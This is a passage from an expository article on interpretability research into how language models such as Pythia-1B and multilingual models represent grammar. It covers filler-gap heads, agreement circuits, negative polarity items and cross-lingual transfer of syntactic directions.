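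They therefore replaced the whole output of one component at a time, which involves no fitting. The results held up with new words and templates. For all seven filler-gap constructions, the same few heads carried information from the filler to the verb, especially two in layer 7 and one in layer 9 (counting from 0). This supports the 2025 study's main conclusion with a method that avoids that study's weakness. It also places the common factor in the middle of the model's 16 layers.

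Kumon and Yanaka did not find a shared mechanism for every grammatical phenomenon they studied. "Any" and "ever" normally need a suitable context, so one can say "No student has liked any" but not "The student has liked any". Suitable contexts include negation, "if", "only", questions and superlatives, and linguists have tried to find one rule that covers them all. An early proposal was that they all support inferences from the general to the specific, as "No student owns a dog" implies "No student owns a poodle". But in Pythia-1B, the components that mattered varied across the eight constructions tested. The model may conform to the linguists' rule without tacitly knowing it, or the rule may be wrong, since later linguists argued that different words need different kinds of context.

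Finally, the researchers multiplied the output of the three filler-gap heads by up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. Accuracy rose on most filler-gap sentences where there was room for improvement, including types the researchers had not used to find the heads. It also rose for agreement, but only when a distracting phrase or clause came between subject and verb.

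So these heads are not specific to filler-gap constructions, and perhaps they connect a verb with an earlier phrase on which it depends. That doesn't mean the model has a single rule for gaps and agreement, because one head can carry different information along different directions. In the 2025 study, the direction for gaps had much less effect on agreement. The two phenomena therefore share a cause at the level of heads but largely not at the level of directions.

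### Across kinds of agreement and across languages

In English, agreement holds between subjects and verbs, but also in phrases like "these keys" (not "this keys") and "the girls hurt themselves" (not "herself"). In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched seven models for the units that responded most to each of 67 English grammatical phenomena. The various kinds of agreement had overlapping sets of units, and the models' grammatical performance depended on the units identified. The same overlap appeared in Russian and Chinese. In a comparison of 57 languages, those with more similar structures shared more units for subject-verb agreement. However, overlap is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than a successful swap, because the same units could be in different states for different kinds of agreement.

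Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) made such swaps between languages in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They found a direction for a grammatical contrast in one language and used it to change the model's predictions in another. They tested subject-verb agreement, the choice between "he" and "she", and filler-gap questions in four models, using fifteen languages in all. The effects were consistently larger than when they tested a direction on a different phenomenon or on unrelated, ungrammatical continuations.

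The effects were also stronger between languages with more similar grammar. They exceeded the controls even between languages with different scripts, where shared spellings can't explain them. In mGPT, the only model whose training data were public, the typicality of a language's grammar predicted its transfer to and from other languages better than the amount of training text did. This result is only suggestive because it rests on at most 13 languages.

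One can describe a model that handles English and Italian as having two grammars, each with its own agreement rule, or as having one agreement rule with two sets of words and endings. The two descriptions are equivalent because they yield the same sentences. If changing a direction in the model's activations found using English also changes the verb in Italian, agreement in the two languages shares a cause, which favours the single rule. But the effect weakens as the languages become less similar, so no single rule seems to cover all languages equally well.

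A similar question arises within English. "I speak", "you speak" and "they speak" have the same verb form, and only "she speaks" differs. A grammarian can say that every English verb agrees with its subject, usually through a silent ending, or that English has just one rule, which adds "-s" in the third person singular. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence. It compares the attention heads that mattered for verb forms in 29 languages, in five families of models. Languages whose verbs change with the subject relied on similar heads. The heads used for English were more like theirs when the task involved the third person singular than when the verb stayed the same.

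This counts slightly in favour of the single rule for "-s". But when the verb doesn't change, a swap can have little effect, so random variation could make the important heads look different even if the model were computing a silent ending. The prompts were also instructions to conjugate a verb, and a model might use different heads to produce "she speaks" in a conjugation than in an ordinary sentence.

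### Overlapping shortcuts

A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt that the models know any grammatical rules. Perhaps they have many shortcuts that happen to overlap, such as "plural noun, so plural verb" and "question word, so no object". Partial overlap would explain the partial transfer, and the failures with adverbs and with "what" look like the limits of particular shortcuts.

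In Pythia-1B's agreement circuit, the swap achieved 82 per cent of the expected change with new subjects and 85 per cent with new verbs, which counts against the sceptic's view that overlap comes only from familiar words. The results for "any" and "ever" also count against it. Those eight constructions all end in the same two words but had no common mechanism, while the filler-gap constructions had one despite more varied endings. Shared words are evidently not enough to produce a common mechanism, and the method doesn't find one in every group of constructions that linguists put together.

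A single shortcut that serves many constructions is harder to exclude. The subject is the first noun in all four constructions that Yao and colleagues used, so a mechanism that copied the first noun's number would pass every swap between them. The circuit also worked at 85 per cent in sentences that opened with a phrase of place, which counts against this shortcut if the phrase contained a noun, as such phrases usually do. A sharper test would use "The athlete that the managers", where the next verb has to agree with the second noun. If the activations for a plural subject from "The keys to the cabinet" also controlled that verb, this would suggest that the circuit handles subjects in general. Marks and colleagues found less overlap for sentences of this kind in their smaller model, so the swap could well fail. If it did, Pythia-1B would know a rule only for the subject of the main clause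 and would need another for the subject of a relative clause.
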